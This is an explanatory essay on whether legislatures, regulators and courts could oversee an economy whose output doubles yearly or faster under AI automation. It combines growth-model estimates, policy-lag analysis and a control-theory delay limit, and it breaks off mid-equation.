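# Can Institutions Oversee an Economy That Doubles Faster Than They Can Decide?

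## What doubling times, decision cycles and oversight mean

An economy's doubling time is how long its output takes to double at its current growth rate. At 3% a year, close to the world economy's growth rate in recent decades, output doubles about every 23 years. Modern legislatures, courts and regulators developed in economies that grew about that fast or slower, and many of them take years to reach a single binding decision. This has mostly been tolerable because the economy was still much the same when the decision came.

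In some growth models, AI systems and robots do nearly all the work, and output doubles in about a year and later in weeks. Economists dispute these models. The milder end of that range is called explosive growth, which means world output growing about ten times faster than today, usually 30% a year or more. The questions are whether institutions that need years to decide could still oversee such an economy, which parts of their work would fail first, and what has made institutions faster in the past.

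### Technology can speed up while people do not

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from the premise that AI systems will soon do research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that the effort AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold a year. Once AI effort rivals human effort, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. Even after allowing for diminishing returns and experiments that can't be sped up, they think a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not.

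To show what this would do to decision-makers, they imagine history running ten times faster, so that everything from 1925 to 2025 happens in the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took 13 days, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

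The argument depends on technology speeding up while people go on reading, arguing and learning at the old pace. If everything sped up tenfold, including the president's thinking, only the dates would change. Slowing people down would have the same effect as speeding technology up, so in a second version of the thought experiment the century takes its normal hundred years, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions add their own delays, since treaties take years to negotiate and officials serve terms of several years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, but think human brains and institutional calendars would still slow decisions.

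None of this is evidence about how any real institution would behave, and the missile crisis is also an example of a government acting quickly. A government that often needs years to pass a statute got through a nuclear confrontation in 13 days. The president already had the authority to act, and his advisers needed no persuading that the matter was urgent. So the thought experiment supports a claim about which things are hard to speed up, but it is much weaker support for a claim about how slow a given institution has to be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a more guarded claim, that regulators, democratic procedures and legal frameworks "might lag behind" if AI capabilities accelerate sharply.

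In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that now carries his name. Early in a technology's life, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, scholars of technology have returned to the dilemma ever since. Genus and Stirling complain that most who cite it skip his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that people can still correct later. Faster growth would leave less time to learn about a technology's harms before it becomes entrenched. It would also produce evidence of harm sooner, but someone would still have to collect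 and interpret that evidence.

Legal scholars call the growing gap between rapid technological change and the slower adaptation of law the pacing problem. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) applies the idea to robots that run on general AI models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to AI systems in general. According to the report, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Its example is a rule some governments use to decide which AI models need extra risk management, based on how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by spending computing power when the model answers, which the rule does not count.

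That is a problem of novelty, where the rule no longer fits what it regulates. Doubling times concern quantity. A rule that takes three doubling times to adopt can fit perfectly and still arrive when there is eight times as much to regulate as when the trouble started. Fast growth would probably bring both problems, but only the second is simple to calculate.

### From growth rates to growth per decision

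If output grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its starting level. It has doubled when that factor reaches 2, which gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 3% this is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. For 30% it is 0.693 / 0.262, about 2.6 years, and for 100% it is exactly one year.

The other quantity is the decision cycle, meaning the time from the appearance of a problem to a binding institutional response that takes effect. Call its length C and the doubling time D. The cycle then contains C/D doublings, so during one cycle the economy grows by a factor of

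2^(C/D).

In a made-up case, a new kind of warehouse robot starts injuring people when 1,000 of the robots are at work. The number of robots grows at the same rate as the economy, and a binding safety rule takes effect three years after the injuries start.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Robots at work when the rule takes effect | Cycle that would have kept the number to 1,093 |
|---|---|---|---|
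| 3% | 23 years | 1,093 | 3 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2,197 | about 4 months |
| 100% | 1 year | 8,000 | about 47 days |

Only the ratio of decision time to doubling time matters. If the economy doubled every year, a regulator that takes three years to act today would have to act in about 47 days just to keep its current ratio.

The formula assumes a steady growth rate, so its result is too low if growth speeds up during the cycle. The doubling time that matters to a regulator is often that of the activity it oversees, which can be far shorter than that of the whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, which means it doubles about every eleven weeks, while the world economy takes more than two decades to double. An AI regulator could therefore face this problem long before explosive growth appears in the national accounts.

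### Four lags

A three-year cycle is the sum of several delays. The usual way of separating them comes from economic policy. Milton Friedman (1948), in *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, warned that a government trying to smooth out booms and slumps could make them worse, because its stimulus might arrive after recovery had begun. He split the delay into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Economists were still using this division when the Brookings Institution paper *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quoted it to explain the case against active management of the economy.

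The middle of Friedman's three lags combines the time needed to make a decision with the time needed to implement it, and these can be shortened in different ways. He pointed out that even if officials have settled new tax rates in advance, they still have to inform taxpayers, circulate forms and give businesses time to change their procedures. Counting decision and implementation separately gives four lags.

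The recognition lag is the time it takes to notice the problem. Liu gives an example of why it can be long. Mobile robots take over the carrying in a warehouse while the workers go on picking and packing. The work and the demand for labour have changed, but employment statistics don't show this because they record whether people have jobs, and all the workers still do.

The decision lag comes next and is the time it takes to choose a response. It varies widely with the tool. In Friedman's account, a central bank can buy or sell securities very promptly, while changing the tax structure takes considerably longer. The implementation lag is the time it takes to put the choice into force, and the effect lag is the time the choice then takes to work. Friedman thought legal or administrative reform could do little to shorten the effect lag.

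The three years in the robot example might consist of six months to notice the injuries, eighteen months to agree on a rule, nine months to bring it into force and three months for warehouses to become safer. Even if the legislature decided instantly, the other steps would take eighteen months, and in an economy that doubles every year the number of robots would grow 2.8-fold in that time. The lags also depend on one another. Friedman suspected that the tools that are quickest to use are the slowest to work, though he called much of the analysis conjectural. In his account, public spending takes longest to start but creates jobs almost at once, while central bank purchases start quickly but take longest to have an effect.

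Two devices shorten the early lags. Delegated power is authority that a legislature gives an executive body in advance, so that the body can act without a new law. An automatic trigger is a response set in advance that starts when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, without a new human decision. Unemployment benefit works much like this, since payments rise as people lose their jobs, without a vote. Friedman favoured automatic reactions because they have no recognition lag and good administration can make the delay before they start negligible.

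Response time also depends on what counts as a response. Liu would count only a "substantive" one, which means a change in an enforceable obligation, a formal review, a funded programme or actual help for the people affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. The decision cycle is longer than this response time, because a newly opened review binds nobody. Liu also warns that a regulator may respond quickly to everything it can see and still be far behind if firms report only a small share of what they deploy.

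### What overseers do

Oversight consists of six functions, and an ordinary restaurant is subject to all of them. The health department counts cases of food poisoning in the city (measuring). The council writes a hygiene code (setting rules). An official licenses the kitchen before it opens (granting permission), and an inspector occasionally visits unannounced (monitoring). If she finds rats, the department fines the owner or closes the restaurant (enforcing). The owner can appeal to a court, and an auditor checks that the inspectors aren't taking bribes (reviewing the overseers).

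Private bodies do some of this work. The EU, for instance, often writes a general requirement into law and leaves the detail to a harmonised standard, which is a type of European technical standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The law can be in force before the standard is available.

Implementation and enforcement may matter more than rule-setting, which is what complaints about slow institutions tend to focus on. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds in 2024. The panel largely agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical detail. The panel was small and included hardly anyone from industry, and its answers are opinions, though from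 people close to the work.

The restaurant's licence is a form of prior approval, in which an activity may not start until an institution agrees, so a delay keeps the restaurant closed. The order to shut it is after-the-fact enforcement. The activity goes ahead and correction comes later, so during a delay the restaurant keeps serving meals from a kitchen with rats in it. The factor 2^(C/D) matters most for enforcement, where it gives how much an activity grows before an institution stops it.

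Prior approval therefore looks like the safer design for a fast economy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes licensing and mandatory evaluations for advanced AI as gates that developers must pass before scaling up further. But these requirements need lasting political support, and applicants lose more from each month of waiting when the economy is doubling every year. The paper also points to military and economic competition, which could override the requirements because those who adopt powerful technologies tend to gain ground on those who resist them.

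### Slowness on purpose

Some delay is only backlog and could be removed without loss, but other delay serves a purpose. Consultation lets people who know an industry explain why a draft rule won't work. Due process gives an accused firm time to see the evidence and answer it. A consensus rule keeps a narrow majority from binding countries or companies that would then refuse to comply. Robert Kennedy's remark is another example, since he thought the extra days had led to a less dangerous decision.

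The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead. This gives outsiders a chance to prepare, but two weeks is a long delay in a pandemic. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the rule as a possible reason why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after the announcement of the trial results.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that the law should not try to keep up with technology at all. Lawmakers who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and their guesses can lock in early designs and tend to favour the large incumbents best placed to shape the rules. Dickinson would rather rely on general law that predates the technology, such as fraud law or tort law (which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them). He also objects that when formal rulemaking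 becomes too cumbersome, agencies often move faster by using guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and leave regulators less accountable to the public.

His approach has the advantage of speed, because a rule that already exists has no decision lag. A worker injured by a robot can sue today. But it leaves most of the work to courts, which decide cases one at a time and after the harm has occurred, and the economy grows as much during a three-year lawsuit as during a three-year rulemaking.

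## How fast growth models say an economy could double

Forecasts of what AI will do to economic growth run from almost nothing to several doublings a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares some of them. Figures from the economist Daron Acemoglu work out at about 0.12 percentage points of extra growth a year, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. The fast forecasts assume that machines will be able to do nearly all the work people do, and that factories will produce those machines much as they produce cars.

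### Workers that come out of a factory

A bakery with four bakers and one oven gains a lot from a second oven and almost nothing from a tenth, because nobody is free to use it. Economists describe whole economies in a similar way. A common version is

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3,

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is the level of technology. If capital doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by only 23%, since 2^0.3 is 1.23. The next doubling of capital costs twice as much and again adds 23%. Investment alone therefore gets weaker and weaker, and long-run growth has to come from more workers or better technology.

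If a robot run by an AI system can do any job a person can, labour becomes one more thing the economy produces. Doubling the robots and other machines doubles output, and the larger output can be used to double them again. Nothing in the equation slows this down. The speed of growth depends on how long the existing machines take to build a second set of themselves. Output can keep doubling even if technology doesn't improve. If the robots also do research, A rises too, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before.

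The models produce two predictions, fast but steady growth and growth that keeps accelerating, and the evidence for each is different.

### Growth modes and a broken loop

The idea that doubling times could fall to weeks is older than modern AI. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. He found three eras. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over. (It was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, which he put down to an unfinished transition.)

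Farming therefore grew about 246 times faster than hunting, and industry 144 times faster than farming. If the next era were faster than industry by a similar factor, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision is misleading because the estimate comes from three ratios, one of which compares hunting with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. Another way of fitting the same data, in the same paper, gives a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a blog essay, finds the extrapolation reasonable but says there aren't strong reasons to expect the eras to follow any pattern.

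Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for why growth sped up, which Hanson's curves do not. For most of history, more ideas meant more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The growth rate took thousands of years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to reach 3%. Around 1880, richer families began having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since 1900. AI systems that can replace workers and researchers would restore this feedback, because extra output could pay for more AI systems.

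Davidson put the probability of explosive growth at more than one in three if such systems existed. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightened the 30% threshold by requiring world output to exceed its previous peak by 30% within a year, so that recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

### The condition for accelerating growth

Erdil and Besiroglu also made the loop precise. In their model machines do all the work, so labour drops out of the equation as a separate item:

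Y = A · K^β.

The exponent β measures how much output rises when the economy has more of everything it can build. Technology improves through research according to

(1/A) · dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ,

where I is the amount invested in research. The λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and the φ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Growth accelerates if

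λ/φ + β > 1.

If output grows at a rate g and constant shares of it go into machines and research, the stock of machines also grows at about g. Technology grows more slowly, at (λ/φ)·g, because ideas are getting harder to find. Together they allow output to grow at (λ/φ + β)·g. If λ/φ + β is exactly 1, growth of 10% supports continued growth of 10%. If it is larger, growth of 10% supports a faster rate, which in turn supports an even faster one.

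The calculation uses 0.32 for λ/φ, an estimate for the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In an economy that still needs human workers, β is about 0.3, as in the bakery equation. The sum is 0.62, which is below 1, so growth can't feed on itself. With full automation, β should arguably be 1, since a second copy of every mine, power station, factory and robot ought to produce as much as the first. The sum is then 1.32, and growth can feed on itself. β could fall short of 1 if something the economy can't build, such as land, became scarce. But it would have to fall to 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, where doubling all the machines raises output by only about 60%, before growth stopped feeding on itself.

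The condition determines the shape of the curve but not when growth passes 30%. Taken literally, the curve reaches infinite output at a definite date. Davidson responds that every model applies only within limits, and that this one would stop applying before the economy reached physical limits.

A second calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu does give a speed, and it leaves out research. They ask how cheap AI workers must be for the economy to grow by more than 30% a year just by building more of them. If the economy saves a share s of its output, each worker must cost less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7). They estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000, so saving 20% of output would be enough, and many Western countries have saved that much. But the brain estimate is very uncertain. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, the hardware would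 cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced, so explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. The hardware cost also excludes robot bodies.

### How long robots would take to copy themselves

Davidson returned to the question with Rose Hadshar in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note. They used two methods to estimate how fast robots could multiply at first, with today's physical technology and AI systems doing all the thinking.

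One estimate starts with US manufacturing, which uses capital worth about twice what it produces in a year. If it produced nothing but more capital, it would need about two years to duplicate itself. Better management by AI systems might cut that by a factor of two to four, giving an estimated doubling time of a year or less.

The other method starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that works day and night at the pace of the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Doubling the number of robots takes longer because it also requires new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. Including those costs raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour in robot manufacturing brings it back to about one. Forethought puts less weight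 on this method. Its appendix ends with a looser estimate than its summary, "a few years, rather than months or decades".

One estimate of the upper limit on speed comes from biology. Some bacteria double within hours, but a bacterium is far too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats are stronger and cleverer, and in good conditions a rat population doubles in about six weeks. Living things that can sense and act do reproduce this fast, so no law of physics forbids it. This doesn't show that engineers or AI systems could ever build machines that match a rat.

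Forethought's account of how the doubling time could shrink from a year to weeks relies on learning by doing. As an industry's total output grows, its costs fall, and in the US economy as a whole, three doublings of output have roughly halved costs. If robots followed that pattern and started with a doubling time of one year, they would double three times at that speed, three times at six months each and three times at three months each. After a little over five years, there would be 512 times as many robots, doubling every six and a half weeks. If halving costs took five doublings instead of three, reaching that speed would take almost nine years. If another part of the system, such as power stations, got cheaper more slowly, it would hold back everything else.

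### Input-output tables and the fastest possible economy

The most detailed estimate is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. He starts with the US government's input-output tables, the newest of which describe 2017. These tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

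The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if all its output goes back into production. If $100 of machines could make $60 of new machines a year after covering their own materials and repairs, the stock of machines could grow by 60% a year. The calculation is harder for a real economy because steelworks need electricity, power stations need steel, and both need builders. Von Neumann's method finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, so that none holds back the others. Binder applied the method to an economy where robots and computers replace workers and technology stays fixed, and found that output would double roughly every year.

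His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates, and each row includes the obstacles in the rows above it.

| Obstacle added | Machines used as much as today | Every plant staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
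| Dearer mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

With every obstacle included and machines used no harder than today, output takes three years to double, slightly longer than the 2.6-year threshold for explosive growth. The doubling time depends heavily on the last row. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. In a milder case in Binder's article, half of output is reinvested and output doubles every 20 months. He thinks even that may be cautious, because a country or company that reinvests less than its rivals soon falls behind them.

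The article also says that making robots and chips ten times more expensive would not slow growth significantly, but in the technical series that change lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Other assumptions make his estimate too slow. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that an automated economy could drop its offices, build cheaper short-lived equipment and revive older methods that used more labour and less machinery, which shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months.

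All these figures describe an economy already reorganised around growth, which today's is not. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output and would have to make up 17%, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity is slow to expand because power stations are expensive and the industry is already large. Electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so institutions would face very fast growth for some time before yearly doubling.

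*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar speed with a much simpler example. If an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are doing so, the number of factories doubles about every 2.5 years.

Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. GDP adds up goods at their prices, and prices collapse when machines make everything, including more machines. If cars became a hundred times cheaper and people bought a hundred times as many, spending on cars would not change. Statisticians correct for falling prices, but the correction is less reliable when the goods are new. The economist Phil Trammell even says, in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, that "real GDP is not a quantity". So Binder's yearly doubling and an economist's GDP forecast measure different things. For oversight, physical output is often the more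 useful measure, since an inspector has to visit a factory whatever its products sell for.

### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public, carried out between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was that the US economy would grow 2.5% a year, doubling about every 28 years.

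Economists also considered a scenario of rapid AI progress in which, by 2030, AI systems run companies as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots do every task in autonomous factories. They gave this scenario a 14% chance. Even if it came true, their median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year, which would double output in 20 years. They saw an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7%. At 7%, output doubles in about ten years, so Binder's one-year doubling is far outside that range.

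In their working paper on the survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so doubt about the technology doesn't fully explain the economists' forecasts. This counts against Binder's argument, in his technical series, that a forecast of slow growth is really a forecast that full automation won't happen. The economists did expect less than full automation, since they forecast that 55% of adults would still be in the labour force in 2050. But the scenario they were given already had robots doing all the work in some factories, and those are the factories that would have to copy themselves.

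People who doubt that growth could become much faster point out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. The last reason is the weakest, because someone in 1400 could have used the same reasoning to rule out the growth of 1900.

### Unautomated tasks, slow adoption and scarce materials

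Some work may resist automation, because machines can't do it or because people want a human to do it, as with carers or singers. Growth could then stall for lack of workers to do it. Binder replies that workers can move to these tasks as machines take over the others. If one task in 20 still needs people, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, and by then somebody will probably have automated the remaining tasks.

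Erdil and Besiroglu have a more general version. If a share f of tasks resists automation and the rest become almost free, output can rise by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly one task substitutes for another. With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. With f at 25% and ρ at −2, which they consider pessimistic, it rises eightfold, and that would still count as explosive growth if it happened in less than eight years. Binder's 20-fold is the most cautious case of the same formula, in which no task can stand in for any other. So the argument comes down to the size of f. If a quarter of all work has to stay human, the cautious case allows a fourfold rise, and after two doublings the boom is over.

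Binder is less worried about slow adoption. He says it would delay the explosion but not stop it, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like railways, and says generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But a long enough delay would also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of output rising 10,000-fold over 80 years. Growth would then be 12% a year, with output doubling every six years, which would be extraordinary but not explosive. They think the change could plausibly take about 30 to 40 years at most. Over 35 years, the same rise would mean growth of 30% a year.

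Raw materials and space limit how long fast growth can last. Buildings and roads cover about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, and sunlight supplies roughly a thousand times the energy people use. If land needs grew in proportion to output, the economy could grow somewhat less than a hundredfold, or about six doublings, before land ran out. Binder expects oil to run short first, once the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would push the doubling time closer to two years than one.

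Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also worried that advanced chip factories might be too complex to double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, though he admitted that he had not studied them in detail. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder partly answers this in the article, where he writes that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, which is only three or four doublings. Beyond that, people would need other reasons to want growth, and those suggested in the discussion included arms races.

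Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and thought each was unlikely to block explosive growth. Several unlikely obstacles can still add up: if five each had an independent 20% chance of blocking it, the chance that at least one would is about two in three. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are not independent, because AI capable enough to get past one could probably get past others. If AI that can do most work arrives this century, they consider explosive growth "about as likely as not", which they define as 33% to 66%. Binder offers no such probability. An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder complained that his analyses prove an industrial explosion possible and "say very little about its likelihood".

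### Could institutions hold growth down themselves?

Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the possibility that regulation could keep growth slow, in which case no one would have to oversee an economy that doubles every year. Training advanced AI takes huge amounts of computing hardware, which is hard to hide, so governments could restrict large training runs as they restrict nuclear power. They could also use copyright law to keep data from developers, or require human supervision in hospitals and courts. Such supervision would work like an unautomated task, because people would have to do it and factories can't make more people. A frightening failure of an AI system could create the political will for these restrictions.

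How strong the brake is depends on what it does. Suppose an institution makes all new capital wait for some fixed time before anyone can use it. Binder's series has a simplified model of such delays. If capital would grow at a rate r with no wait, and the wait lasts τ years, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = r · e^(−gτ).

The machines that start work today are the ones people ordered τ years ago, when the economy was smaller, and the last factor accounts for that. With r at 0.8, close to Binder's rate before delays, the equation gives these doubling times:

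| Wait before new capital can be used | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| 1 year | 17 months |
| 3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 4.3 years |

Even with a ten-year wait for every machine and building, the economy would double about five times as fast as it does now. This fits Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder, that output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. But his fastest estimates, of four to eight months, assume no regulatory delay.

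Limiting the number of approvals slows growth much more than delaying them does, and a ban slows it even more. If a licensing office can approve only 100 factories a year, however many companies apply, the country gains at most 100 factories a year and exponential growth ends. Requiring prior approval would have the same effect wherever the number of reviewers can't grow as fast as the number of applications.

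Binder accepts that regulation will slow automation, but he argues that stopping it altogether would be very hard, since nearly any country could host an automated economy and would grow rich from it. When one American state keeps the robots out, production moves to another. If the United States gives up the technology and China doesn't, China ends up with a far larger industrial base. With production doubling every year, a two-year head start means four times the output, including weapons. If both countries agreed to stop, they would still have to prevent every other country from building or importing the robots. The temptation would never go away, and Binder thinks some country would give in to it.

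Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion, putting the chance that regulation blocks explosive growth at 10% to 33%. Their historical example is Britain, which from the 1780s forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export important machines. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government had given up by the 1840s. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and has not stopped more countries from getting the bomb. Software also keeps needing less hardware to reach the same performance, so a rule based on large computing centres would catch less each year.

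The reply is strong against a single country acting alone, but weaker against a few countries that control something everyone needs. By Binder's own account, the machine tools for building robots are in short supply at the start, so a permissive country without them would have to import them. The British case is also a poor match, because Britain was trying to keep an advantage to itself and never tried to stop industrialisation at home.

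Moving also takes time. A country with 1% of world output that doubled every year would need between six and seven years to match what the rest of the world produces today. That may be long enough for other governments to copy it or pressure it. If they did neither, the fastest growth would happen where oversight was weakest, and stricter countries would have to deal with the resulting products, pollution and weapons without authority over the factories.

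### What already doubles this fast

In 2021 Davidson reported that the economist William Nordhaus had searched economic data for early signs of such an acceleration and found none. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth within the next couple of decades. But some individual industries already double much faster than the economy as a whole.

Software efficiency has doubled fastest. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates, with wide margins of error, that the computing image-recognition programs needed for the same result halved every 9 to 16 months. The computing that AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years. Among physical goods, Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all gone through periods of doubling about every two years. The world's total stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

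Humanoid robots are the physical product most likely to double in number in less than a year, because so few exist. Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 ever built as of May 2025, and at that scale a few large factories could double the total within months. In Binder's model, production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Going from 100,000 to ten million takes fewer than seven doublings, and if that happened in four years, each doubling would take about seven months. This growth is weak evidence about the whole economy, since almost any successful new product doubles quickly while it is rare. But a regulator responsible for humanoid robots would still have to keep up with it.

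### Four doubling times

The comparisons with real institutions in the following sections use four speeds.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | World growth in recent decades |
| 2.6 years | 30% | The threshold for explosive growth |
| 1 year | 100% | Estimates for fully automated production with today's methods |
| 6 weeks | About 400-fold | An upper limit, by analogy with rats |

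Only the first figure describes an economy that has existed. The one-year figure rests on detailed calculations, but they assume full automation and several years of rebuilding beforehand. The six-week figure is much more speculative, and growth at that speed could not last. An economy with room to grow a hundredfold would reach that limit in about 40 weeks, less time than many institutions now take to make one decision.

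## How much delay a correcting institution can tolerate

The factor 2^(C/D) gives the growth of a harm before an institution makes one decision, but much oversight consists of repeated corrections. A central bank or a licensing agency looks at the latest figures, adjusts its policy and looks again. If the figures are old, it may keep correcting long after the need has passed, and so do damage itself. Engineers who design autopilots and chemical plants have the same problem and have worked out how much delay such a system can tolerate.

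### A city that counts its drones late

Suppose a city wants 10,000 delivery drones but has 11,000. Without intervention, the number would double every year. The city already withdraws enough permits to hold a fleet of 10,000 steady, but not enough for 11,000, so the excess of 1,000 also doubles every year. The same withdrawals would shrink a fleet of fewer than 10,000. To correct the excess, the city starts withdrawing additional permits every month, equal to one-twelfth of the excess in its latest report.

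In symbols,

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ).

Here x is the harm, in this case the excess drones, and a is the rate at which it grows when left alone. The strength of the response is k, and τ is the delay, so x(t−τ) is the harm as it stood τ years ago. Yearly doubling makes a equal to ln 2, or 0.69, and withdrawing a twelfth each month makes k equal to 1. Solving the equation for two different delays gives these results:

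| Years since corrections began | Excess with a six-month delay | Excess with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 711 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 360 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 168 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 35 | 917 |
| 6 | 16 | −1,333 |
| 8 | 3 | −10,000 |

The excess fades away with a six-month delay but more than doubles with a two-year delay, because the city is responding to the smaller problem of two years earlier. Then the city overshoots. In year five it withdraws permits at close to its fastest pace because it is acting on the peak of year three, although the excess has already fallen to 917. By year eight no drones are left, but the latest report still shows 8,667.

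### The limit of 1.44 doubling times

Changing k, the strength of the response, would not bring the harm under control in the slower city. The response has to be stronger than a, the rate at which the harm grows, or the harm outgrows it even when the figures are current. If the response is too strong, it overshoots. A longer delay lowers this upper limit, and the slower city's delay is long enough that no value of k meets both conditions.

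Hwang and Hwang, in *On Stabilization of First-Order Plus Dead-Time Unstable Processes Using PID Controllers*, calculated the limits for industrial processes that run away if nobody controls them. They looked for the strength at which a swing neither grows nor fades. In the notation of the drone example, that strength is

k = a / cos θ, where tan θ = θ / (aτ),

and θ is an angle in radians between zero and a quarter turn. When aτ is 0.5, any k between a and 2.54a works. When aτ is 0.9, k has to lie between a and 1.17a. The tangent of such an angle is always larger than the angle itself, so the equation has a solution only while aτ is below 1. Once aτ reaches 1, no strength works.

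Since a is ln 2 divided by the doubling time D, the condition aτ < 1 becomes

τ < D / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 D.

If a harm doubles every year, a correcting institution can tolerate a delay of at most about 17 months. This delay runs from a change in the harm to the effect of the response, so it includes all four lags.

D in this formula is the doubling time of the harm, which need not grow as fast as output. If the number of robots doubles every year while injuries per robot halve, injuries don't grow at all, and a sufficiently gentle response can cope with any delay. If the harm comes from robots colliding with one another, it could grow with the square of their number. It would then double every six months, and the limit would fall to about nine months.

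### Acting on the trend

The city in the example considers only the size of the excess, but it could also consider whether the excess is rising or falling. Its year-five report describes year three, when the excess was large but had stopped growing, which would have been a reason to ease off. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* makes the same point about a car's cruise control, where responding to the rate of change opposes sudden changes in speed and tends to damp out oscillations.

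Adding this to the equation gives

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ) − c·x′(t−τ),

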